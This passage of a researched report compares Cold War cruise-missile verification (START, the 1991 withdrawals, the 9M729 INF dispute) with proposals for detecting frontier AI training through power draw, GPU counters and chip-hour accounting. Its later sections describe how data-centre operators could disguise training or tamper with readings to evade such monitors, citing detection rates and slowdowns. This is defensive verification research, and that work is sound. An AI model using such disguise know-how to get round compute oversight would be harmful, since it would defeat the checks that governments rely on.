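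The ceiling was higher than the 758 nuclear Tomahawks the United States planned to buy, so the Navy did not have to give up any. The two sides also agreed not to build SLCMs with more than one nuclear warhead, and to exchange confidential figures each year on nuclear SLCMs with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres. They promised to keep looking for effective verification methods but provided for no inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that some American analysts thought the declarations merely covered up a disagreement that would otherwise have blocked START. Others welcomed the declarations because they would make the Soviet programme less secret.

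START did limit air-launched cruise missiles, but it counted most of them by the bomber instead of the missile, under rules summarised by the Office of Technology Assessment. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads toward a ceiling of 6,000, although it could carry up to 20 missiles. Each Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to 16. These rules covered the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers, and each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. The United States could therefore have had 3,000 missiles on 150 bombers that counted as only 1,500 warheads. The two sides accepted this inaccuracy because each could reliably count the other's bombers, which are large and use known air bases.

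START did not count conventional ALCMs, but it required any long-range ones to be visibly different from nuclear ones. The treaty's inspection annexes, beginning with *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*, describe the checks. The owner first had to exhibit any new conventional type. Inspectors then measured its distinguishing features and used a radiation detector to confirm that the missile was not nuclear.

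Later, inspectors could visit weapons stores at bases whose bombers were not supposed to carry nuclear ALCMs. On each visit they could select up to three missiles or missile-sized containers. If a detector found radiation from a container, the owner had to open it. Inspectors could also have containers of declared conventional ALCMs opened without a suspicious reading, but no more than three in three years. If one in 20 of those containers had held a nuclear missile, three random openings would have had only about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of finding one.

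These rules would have been difficult to apply at sea. START could require new conventional ALCMs to look different from nuclear ones, but the Navy had already bought Tomahawks that looked the same whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment considered counting a fixed number of nuclear SLCMs for each class of ship, as START did with bombers. It found no obvious number, because nuclear missiles were usually a very small part of a ship's load. If the number were set low, a navy could deploy far more nuclear missiles than the treaty counted, while a high number would include missiles the navy did not have.

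### The withdrawals of 1991

Within months of START's signing, both presidents went much further without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 Bush ordered all nuclear SLCMs, along with the Navy's other tactical nuclear weapons, off American ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced a matching withdrawal on 5 October. Hard-line Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought Bush was probably more worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons than about the old arguments over SLCMs.

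For years American officials had refused to limit nuclear SLCMs because they could not verify the limits. Then the United States withdrew its own and expected Moscow to do the same, with no special arrangements for checking. American policy changed because the new political situation made a few hidden Soviet missiles seem less dangerous and a quick withdrawal more valuable, not because detectors had improved.

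The withdrawals were easy to reverse because neither side had promised to destroy its nuclear SLCMs, and either could put them back on ships or build more without breaking a treaty. The United States finished removing its missiles in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Cruise Missiles*, a 2015 paper by Greg Thielmann. Nobody ever verified the Russian withdrawal. In 2006 Russia's defence minister said that three of its multipurpose submarines were carrying tactical nuclear weapons. These may have been torpedoes or anti-ship missiles rather than land-attack missiles. Without inspections or regular declarations, other governments had no agreed way to find out.

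The same paper argues that experience with later treaties and joint research on detecting warheads have made it realistic to confirm whether a missile is nuclear. That would help with missiles that inspectors can reach, but not with hidden stocks.

### The new American missile

The United States is now developing another nuclear SLCM, the SLCM-N. The US retired its last nuclear Tomahawks in 2013, according to Chen's *存在核攻击误判风险，美海军核巡航导弹项目争议不断* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, though Thielmann's paper dates their elimination to 2003. The first Trump administration proposed a replacement in 2018 and the Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept the programme going. Exchange Monitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) reports that Congress has told the Navy to have the missile in service by 2032.

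The programme's funding has been irregular. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists $1.9 billion for fiscal year 2026 and nothing in the administration's request for 2027. Brandon Williams, who heads the agency that builds American nuclear warheads, said in April that money from an earlier spending law was keeping the work on schedule. He expected the new warhead, the W80-5, to be ready before the Navy needed it and planned to request more money for 2028, according to Exchange Monitor's *Williams* (2026).

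In November 2026 the Navy gave Raytheon a contract to further develop the design of the SLCM-N, a nuclear cruise missile (Naval News, *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile*, 2026). The Navy plans to put it on Virginia-class attack submarines, which also carry conventional Tomahawks. Critics cited by Chen warn that an adversary could mistake a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one, because the two would be hard to tell apart from the outside.

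The missile may never enter service. In the commentary *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, Mauroni (2026), who opposes the programme, expects Congress to cancel it now that the Democrats have won both houses in the November elections. If Congress keeps it, the Navy still has time to add features that inspectors could use to distinguish the missile from a conventional one. Adding them would be much cheaper before production starts than after the Navy has bought hundreds of missiles.

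## What did the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile show?

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about a dual-capable missile, Russia's ground-launched 9M729, but neither side had any reason to ask which warhead it carried, because the treaty's ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles. From 2013 until the treaty ended in 2019, the United States and Russia argued about how far the missile could fly and whether an American launcher in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The ban left these questions open, and neither government still had the right to send inspectors.

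### Two kinds of test

The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, without naming the missile or giving evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces American suspicions to 2008. The United States published the designation 9M729 only in late 2017, and a year later it explained how it thought Russia had tested the missile.

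The U.S. State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) gives the fullest public version of the charge. By its account, Russia's Novator design bureau probably began secret work on the missile by the mid-2000s. The 9M729 closely resembled two legal missiles, the navy's Kalibr and the 9M728, a shorter-range GLCM fired from the trucks of the Iskander missile system. At the Kapustin Yar test range, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and also fired it from a mobile launcher, but kept those flights below 500 kilometres. It completed the test programme by 2015.

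Either kind of test could have passed for a legal one, the first as a test of a naval missile and the second as a test of a short-range ground-launched cruise missile. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, the text of a November 2018 press briefing, argues that Russia combined the two kinds of test to develop a banned missile.

The treaty's rules supported the American reading. The test-stand exception did not cover a missile that Russia also fired from a truck. The short flights from the truck did not make the missile legal either, because the treaty defined range as how far the missile could fly on all its fuel and applied that range to every 9M729. The State Department concluded that Russia could break the treaty without flying the missile more than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

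This reasoning works only if both launchers fired the same type of missile. If the long flights had been tests of the Kalibr, they would have been legal. The treaty did not define "type", but the State Department called the 9M729 "clearly a separate and distinguishable weapon". Coats said Russia refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

The public could not check the American case, because it depended on secret intelligence. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, a 2018 essay from the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that a missile fired a long way from Kapustin Yar would have had to land at a test site in Kazakhstan, about 2,000 kilometres away, yet no information about such a flight was public. Russia knew more than the public because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had given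 it the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Coats suspected that Russia asked for more details to find out how the Americans had detected the tests.

### A display near Moscow

Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged it after Washington published its name. After that, Russia disputed only the missile's range. In November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov described the 9M729 as an upgraded Iskander missile. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

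On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed foreign military attachés and journalists an Iskander launcher and a separate missile canister. Officials said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the legal 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not add range. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Topychkanov and Davis write in their SIPRI yearbook chapter, *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, that it is unclear whether the launcher or the canister contained a 9M729.

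Even a real missile would not have answered the American objection, which was that nobody can see a missile's range by looking at it on a stand. A rough calculation shows why. For a cruise missile in level flight,

range = speed × fuel carried ÷ fuel burned per hour.

A missile that flies at 850 kilometres an hour and burns 150 kilograms of fuel an hour (invented figures) would need about 85 kilograms of fuel to fly 480 kilometres, which the treaty allowed, and about 212 kilograms to fly 1,200 kilometres. The extra fuel would take up about 160 litres, or 80 centimetres of the length of a body half a metre wide. An observer looking at a closed canister could not tell whether a slightly longer missile had a bigger fuel tank or, as Russia said, a bigger warhead. The Russian military expert Mikhail Barabanov, whom SIPRI cites, thought the 9M729 might have a longer range than the 9M728 because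 of larger fuel tanks.

In this dispute, it did not matter whether the warhead was nuclear, but its size mattered indirectly because Russia cited it in explaining the missile's length.

The flight of September 2017 showed only that the missile could fly at least that far, so it could not establish the maximum range either. To determine that, inspectors would have needed to measure the tanks and learn how much fuel the engine burned, or watch a flight that ended with empty tanks.

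### Would an inspection have helped?

The treaty's inspections had ended on 31 May 2001, a few years before the State Department thinks work on the 9M729 began. After that date, either side could visit the other's missiles only by invitation. The Special Verification Commission could still meet, and it discussed the missile in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. The first of these meetings was its first session since 2003, according to Thielmann (2017), in *Can the INF Treaty Survive?*

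Several analysts proposed voluntary visits. Thielmann suggested that Russia let American monitors see the 9M729's launchers at test sites and accept short-notice visits to suspected bases, while the United States opened its missile defence sites to Russian inspectors. SIPRI's essay also recommended a one-time exchange of visits as a goodwill gesture.

In the summer of 2018, Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, doubted that an inspection would settle the dispute. American experts had concluded, without seeing the missile up close, that its range was illegal, and he saw no reason an inspection would change their minds. Russia would keep denying it, and "range capability" was too loosely defined for either side to win on technical grounds. Showing the missile was also risky for Russia, because it might give the Americans firmer evidence. Podvig thought an inspection could work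 only if the United States agreed beforehand to accept the result, which would have meant admitting that its accusation was wrong.

Podvig believed that Russia had never flown the 9M729 to a banned range and had stumbled into the dispute through poor oversight of its defence industry. This now looks doubtful, because Coats's account, published a few months later, contradicts it. But Podvig was right about how Washington would respond to a Russian offer. When Russian diplomats proposed in Geneva on 15 January 2019 to display the missile and demonstrate its range, the American negotiator Andrea Thompson replied that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

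The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. Six weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018), Thompson had said that Russia could instead modify the missile so that it no longer exceeded the permitted range, as long as the change was verifiable. She did not explain how anyone would verify it. If inspectors could not establish the range of the existing missile, they would probably have had the same difficulty with a modified one, unless Russia had shown them how it was built.

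### The price of admitting a violation

The launcher rules made it harder for Russia to back down, because one illegal launcher made every launcher of its type illegal. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, thought Russia had fired the missile from an Iskander launcher and called the result "a treaty compliance nightmare" (The Moscow Times, 2017). If he was right about the launcher, complying would have meant destroying all of Russia's Iskander launchers, most of which had nothing to do with the 9M729.

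Podvig also thought that Russia had used a standard Iskander launcher in the tests, although the 9M729 reportedly entered service on a larger one. He argued that Russia could have given up the few 9M729 units it had in 2018, but not the whole Iskander force. He thought the dispute might be resolved if Russia admitted the violation and showed that the truck used in the tests differed from a standard one. The difference did not have to affect how the truck worked. Under START, a red box attached to the launcher had been enough to distinguish one Russian missile's launcher from another's.

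The type rule was there for a good reason. Without it, Russia could have fired a banned missile from one Iskander truck and kept hundreds of identical trucks ready to do the same. But the rule also made the penalty much larger than the original offence, which gave a government that had broken the treaty, even by accident, a strong reason to keep denying it.

### The launchers in Romania

Russia answered the 2014 charge with three of its own, which Thielmann lists. It complained about the target missiles the United States used in missile defence tests, and about armed American drones, which it said met the treaty's definition of a GLCM. Its third complaint, apparently the one it thought strongest, was about the Mk 41 launcher.

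The Mk 41 is a set of vertical launch tubes that the US Navy uses on its warships. It can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors, which destroy incoming missiles. That was legal at sea, but the United States was installing the same kind of launcher on land, at Aegis Ashore missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. When the dispute began, the Arms Control Association explained that Russia considered these land-based systems to be banned launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles. Ryabkov called the deployment a direct breach of the treaty, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

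The State Department replied in December 2017 that the sites could fire only interceptors. It argued that they lacked the software and other equipment needed to launch cruise missiles, according to Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017).

The United States had the better case on the wording of the type rule. The rule applied to launchers that had held, fired or been tested with a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM), and a Tomahawk fired from a ship was not one. Russia's practical worry was still reasonable. A visitor to the Romanian site could have seen that the tubes resembled those on a destroyer, but not which software the site was running, and the owner could have changed the software after the visitor left. This is a good argument for Thielmann's proposal that Russian inspectors return periodically after a first examination.

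Both accusations arose because the treaty treated nearly identical cruise missiles differently depending on what launched them. Thielmann calls this one of the treaty's built-in weaknesses and expected it to worsen as launchers became more interchangeable. In Geneva, Russia offered to demonstrate the 9M729 if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles, but the United States refused. In February 2019 Russia demanded that the United States destroy the Romanian launcher, and the American mission to NATO answered that the United States was in "full compliance", RFE/RL reported.

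By then both governments were already leaving the treaty. President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing both the Russian violation and China's growing missile force, which the treaty did not limit. Resolving the dispute over the 9M729 might therefore not have saved the treaty. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019, Russia formally did the same on 4 March, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

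On 18 August the United States fired a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres. The test used an Mk 41 launcher, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile*. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the test came only 16 days after the treaty collapsed and would certainly have violated it.

The test proved that an Mk 41 on land could fire a Tomahawk, as Russia had said, but not that the launchers in Romania could have done so with the software and equipment they had. Had the treaty still been in force, the test would have made every launcher of the same type illegal, and the two sides would have had to decide whether those in Romania were of that type.

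### Missiles after the treaty

When the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy missiles in the formerly banned range in any region where the United States had not deployed its own. NATO rejected a matching commitment because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. This was still a disagreement about the missile's range, because a 9M729 that could fly only 480 kilometres would not have broken the promise.

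In October 2020 President Putin proposed inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return, he asked for inspections of the Aegis Ashore sites, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025). Inspecting Kaliningrad would have been easier than carrying out the Geneva proposal, because inspectors would only have had to establish whether the missile was there, not how far it could fly. They could still have missed a hidden one. The United States later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but it withdrew from the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

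Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments. The US Army had taken its new Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks and uses a variant of the Mk 41, to the Philippines and Australia for exercises, and Germany had asked to buy it. In its statement, Russia also complained about HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The United States had used HIMARS to test a new missile beyond 499 kilometres, which would have made every HIMARS truck illegal under the old treaty's rules. Western experts had made the same argument about the Iskander.

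Russia has also built new missiles in the range the INF Treaty banned. In August 2025 Putin announced that series production of the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, had begun, and Belarus was preparing to host it. Russia fired an Oreshnik at western Ukraine in January 2026, its second use of the missile in the war (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia planned to test another ballistic missile, with a range of 800 kilometres (Heins, 2026, *Russia plans to test new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range*).

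The war has also produced the first public physical evidence about the 9M729's range. A Ukrainian official said Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times between 21 August and late October 2025, and twice in 2022, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source said one fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the maximum Russia had claimed. Reuters examined photographs of debris from a strike that day on Lapaiivka, a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729, and Lewis found the engine and other parts consistent with that missile.

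The reported flight distance comes from one side in the war, and a missile launched from Belarus or occupied Ukraine could have flown a shorter distance than one launched from Russia. Russia could also have modified the missile since 2019. Even so, the debris and the reported flight support the American range estimate much better than the Russian one. This evidence became public six years after the treaty ended, and only because Russia fired the missile at a country that could photograph the debris.

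## Can frontier training be told apart from other computing?

A finished training run, unlike the 9M729, leaves no debris to examine, so inspectors would have to recognise the job while the chips were still running it. In laboratory experiments in 2026, researchers used a chip's power draw or built-in counters to tell ordinary training from other work 97 to 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell when they disguised the training, and the experiments covered at most eight chips at once.

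### Purpose and workload

People who call AI chips dual-use often merge the question of whether a cluster's purpose is civilian or military with the question of whether its workload is frontier training.

Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, shows why the two need separate answers. During the 2026 war with Iran, Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Amnesty International USA quotes his argument that any use of Claude did not cross the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude."

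If an inspector put a power meter on the chips running Claude, it would record much the same thing whether the model was ranking a list of targets or planning a hospital's shifts. In both cases, the chips run a prompt through the same parameters and produce an answer piece by piece. More intrusive measurements can reveal more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that reconstructed users' text from physical traces of certain models. But an inspector who used such an attack would be reading customers' private messages, and would still have to find out who acted on the answers.

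The evidence about purpose is in contracts, user accounts and the memories of the people involved. If the head of the company that made the model did not know how it had been used, an inspector in the machine room has little chance of finding out. A rule about training avoids the question of purpose, much as the INF Treaty avoided the question of warheads. It applies whoever the customer is, so inspectors need to recognise only the workload.

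### What the chips are doing

Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of making a language model, teaches the model to predict text. Each training step begins with a forward pass, which runs a batch of text through the model. A backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, then calculates corrections to the model's parameters. The chips share these corrections, and a program called the optimiser applies them. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step.

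This waiting makes the chips' power draw rise and fall together across the whole cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) summarises published measurements in which each cycle takes about a second. The chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of the cycle, and their power draw drops by about 30 per cent while they exchange data. The swing is big enough for grid operators to treat it as an engineering problem.

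Inference has no such shared rhythm. The chips first read the prompt, which keeps their arithmetic units busy, and then write the answer one word or part of a word at a time, which mostly keeps their memory busy. A popular service handles many requests at once, and they start and finish at different times.

Scientific simulation can look more like training. In a weather model, each chip calculates the next few seconds or minutes for its own patch of atmosphere, swaps the values at the edges with neighbouring chips, and waits for the others before continuing. But such programs often use more precise numbers than AI does, and they have no parameters to update.

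Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model writes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. A training step then makes the better attempts more likely. The work therefore alternates between computing similar to inference and computing similar to pre-training.

| Workload | Traffic between chips | Memory | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Heavy, at the same point in every step | Parameters, corrections and the optimiser's records, steady throughout | Regular swing, about once a second |
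| Reinforcement learning | Heavy during updates, lighter while the model writes | Changes between writing and updating | Irregular stretches, then regular ones |
| Inference | Light, unless one model is spread over several chips | Parameters and a record of each open conversation | Irregular, follows demand |
| Scientific simulation | Regular, mostly between neighbours | The state of the simulated system | Often a regular swing |

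These tendencies do not always hold. Scher and Thiergart point out that at the chip level, a large training run and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic.

### From billing records to current probes

The idea of sorting jobs this way began with cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggested that a provider could roughly guess a job's type from data it already keeps for billing. For a more precise answer, it could use technical data from its machines to train a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. Earlier researchers had classified supercomputer jobs quite accurately, some from power draw alone, but Heim and colleagues warned that those results might not hold for frontier AI in a working data centre. The power-draw studies also assumed that nobody was hiding anything. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025),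 in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, added that the measurements could come from network switches as well as the chips.

The broadest experiment so far used counters that Nvidia already builds into its GPUs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, nearly half of them disguised, and inference for 352. The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

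Their classifier, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, correctly classified 98.2 per cent of half-minute windows. It also worked on GPU models whose data it had never seen, at least when nobody had disguised the job. But it wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of non-training windows as training. At a site with 10,000 chips running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips every half minute if the errors were spread evenly. Inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting.

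Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads. Their classifier, tested on models excluded from its training data, put 97 per cent of the recordings in the right category (training, inference or non-AI work). Keeping only one sample in 256 hardly reduced the accuracy, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

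The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power during the optimiser's update. Inference has no such dip because it has no update. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that memory speed probably limits the update, so the arithmetic units do less work and draw less power.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. The declared work was a small model reading prompts, writing answers or sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training in five kinds of disguise. On the test day it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically three seconds after the first training step began, and raised one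 false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This method does not need examples of forbidden work, but its alarms are less informative because they show only that work is undeclared, not that it is training. Harmless non-AI work kept the alarm on almost continuously because Kimpson had not declared it. A run that carried out all the steps of training but discarded every update, and so trained nothing, had the same effect.

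Kimpson also tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The one they had prepared for disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other labelled almost none of the prompt reading as training, but it missed one of the hidden training runs completely. Both laboratories used the same model of GPU, though they sampled and filtered the current differently. An accuracy of 97 per cent in one laboratory therefore does not guarantee similar accuracy in another, still less in someone else's data centre.

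### A meter for the whole site

Putting a probe on every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether one meter on a site's power supply could replace the probes. They simulated sites where one large job, either training or inference, used 90 per cent of the computing power while smaller training jobs ran in the background. Their program checked the site's power draw for a regular fluctuation of between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.

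The beat of a real training run drifts because chips overheat, network links get congested and the slowest part limits the speed of the rest, so simple tests for a fixed frequency miss it. The researchers used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which finds the most plausible path of a drifting frequency through a series of short readings. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, it found at least 96 per cent of the undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less, so an ordinary electricity meter that reports every quarter of an hour would not work.

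All of this evidence is simulated, and the researchers had to devise their own model of how inference draws power. Some lawful work would also trigger the detector. Simulation workloads may have a similar pattern of power use, and so may inference that processes many documents in regular batches. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand for the grid could flatten the signal. Inspectors would then want a meter between that equipment and the chips.

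A bigger drawback for an agreement with a compute threshold is that small, permitted training runs also have a beat, so inspectors would know that training was under way but not how large the run was.

### How much computing did the power pay for?

Since every operation uses energy, an inspector might hope to work out the size of a run from the electricity bill. The energy a site uses is

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead.

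The inspector can measure the left-hand side, but the operator controls every term on the right. The energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage. The overhead includes cooling and idle chips.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty leaves room for. Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Suppose an honest operation could cost anything from *r*(low) to *r*(high), and a hidden one costs *r*(hidden). If the operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, the inspector must still allow for the expensive version, and the difference can pay for hidden work. Leaving aside the overhead, which adds a bit more room, the hidden work can reach

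*h* × (*r*(high) − *r*(low)) ÷ *r*(hidden)

as a share of capacity, provided the machine has time for it. With invented figures, if declared work fills half the machine, honest operations cost between 1.0 and 1.4 units and hidden ones 0.8, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A quarter of the machine's capacity could go to undeclared work without the bill looking wrong.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use less precise numbers, which the chip handles faster. This is a cautious upper limit that real schedules may never reach, but one schedule did hide at least 0.41 of capacity. Measuring power alone is therefore a poor way to enforce a compute threshold. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions.

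### When the operator wants to mislead

An operator can tamper with the measurements. The readings from the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used reach the inspector through software the operator controls, so their 98.2 per cent result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from forgery. An outside probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

The operator can also disguise training by changing how it runs. Scher and Thiergart suspected in 2024 that this would be easy, perhaps by making training 20 per cent slower so that it resembled inference. Later experiments suggest that the slowdown would be larger. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. When tested on each disguise after training on examples of the others, their classifier still caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth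 only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule specifically to detect the dip during the update raised that to at least 98 per cent.

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. The classifier did well against disguises it had learned from, but it recognised between 43 and 87 per cent of new ones designed by someone who had studied its previous version. Training across several chips was easier to detect, with at least 99.6 per cent recognised, which they attribute partly to the traffic between the chips. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, though their largest machine had eight chips.

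In the simulated data centres, the most successful disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs. Training a small real model with this disguise took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. With that overhead, a 29-day run would take about eight weeks. A company racing its competitors might not accept the delay, but a government that badly wanted one forbidden model probably would.

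Researchers cannot yet say that detection works better than disguise. Small teams designed these disguises, mostly tested them on small models and measured the overhead there. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise to beat the detector, and left out the kind of disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expected operators to be able to evade such sensors until researchers had solved several open problems, including predicting how much power a given job on a given cluster should draw and checking from intercepted network traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

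### Reinforcement learning and scattered sites

Even an honest operator's work is becoming harder to classify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because developers now get better results by using more computing on each answer and adapting a finished model has become more powerful.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the model may write an enormous amount of text during training, and the chips writing it are physically doing inference. Training on a passage takes about three times the arithmetic of writing it, since it needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. But a chip that is writing spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Suppose it does arithmetic at a tenth of the rate it manages in training (an invented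 figure), and the model trains once on everything it writes. Writing then takes ten units of chip time for every three units of training, so about 77 per cent of the chip-hours would look like inference, although they account for only a quarter of the arithmetic.

Developers can also put the writing and the updating on separate clusters. An inspector at the first cluster would correctly identify the work as inference, even though it was part of a training run. The agreement has to specify whether that work counts toward a compute threshold, because no classifier can settle the question. The 2026 experiments also don't show how well detectors handle this mix of writing and updating, because their ordinary training runs were supervised training and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from ready-made examples.

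A training run can also be split across several sites. If each site takes many training steps before they combine their results, the links between sites can be much slower than those inside a cluster. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part in such a run. At the speed assumed earlier, that site would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations by itself. Twenty such sites would need about 29 days if the slow links caused no delay. A meter at any one site would detect only a training run well below the threshold, which might be legal, so inspectors would have to show that all twenty sites were working on the same run.

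They would also have to know about all twenty sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Satellites might miss a smaller secret site, such as one with 5,000 H100s, and a classifier can't help at a site without a meter.

### Is there an equivalent of the neutrons?

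The neutron test needed a sign that the owner could not easily remove and a reference that both sides accepted. Nothing in the research on AI chips yet provides both.

The optimiser's update comes closest to such a sign. Training must change a model's parameters, and on a single chip this update shows up as a dip in the current. Unlike plutonium's neutron emissions, which the owner cannot stop, the timing and shape of an update depend on software that the operator writes. Small, permitted training jobs also have updates, so the dip is a sign of training in general, not frontier training.

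Kimpson's recordings of declared work, which Kimpson compares to the measurements used to verify warheads, could serve as the reference. In both cases the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine. Missile inspectors could have a canister opened, but inspectors at a cluster would have to make sure that only the declared work was running during the recording. When Kimpson let some training into the recordings, the detector later missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

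A missile's signature also stays the same far longer than a data centre's. Kimpson made a reference from a few minutes of one session, and in a rough check it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several days largely fixed this for one small model. A commercial operator may serve dozens of models and replace them every few months, and each change could require new recordings with inspectors present.

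Power measurements could still help inspectors decide which machines to look at more closely. The owner of an SS-25 had to do little more than open the canister to resolve an odd neutron reading, but a cluster's operator might have to explain an odd power reading by showing inspectors its code or letting them repeat the job, and either could expose the model.

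## How could inspectors check what a declared cluster has run?

If inspectors can't reliably recognise a job from outside, they could require the operator to record every job and then test the records. They would have to establish that the recorded jobs ran and that the cluster had too little time left to run a forbidden one. Researchers have described ways to do this since 2023, but most of the equipment and some of the methods still need years of work. Inspectors could start counting chips and interviewing staff much sooner.

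Baker and colleagues split the problem into four questions: whether each declared job ran as stated, whether it obeyed the rules, whether the cluster ran anything else, and whether the operator has undeclared clusters. A cheater needs to defeat the checks on only one of these. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to answer all four questions, so if one layer fails, the others can still catch a violation.

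### The chip-hour account

At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. In a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips has

100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million chip-hours,

so the run would use about 8 per cent of them. If inspectors can account for more than 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours, the operator did not have time for the run. The bigger the cluster, the more complete the account has to be.

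| Chips in the cluster | Chip-hours in a year | Share needed for the run | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 79% | more than 21% |
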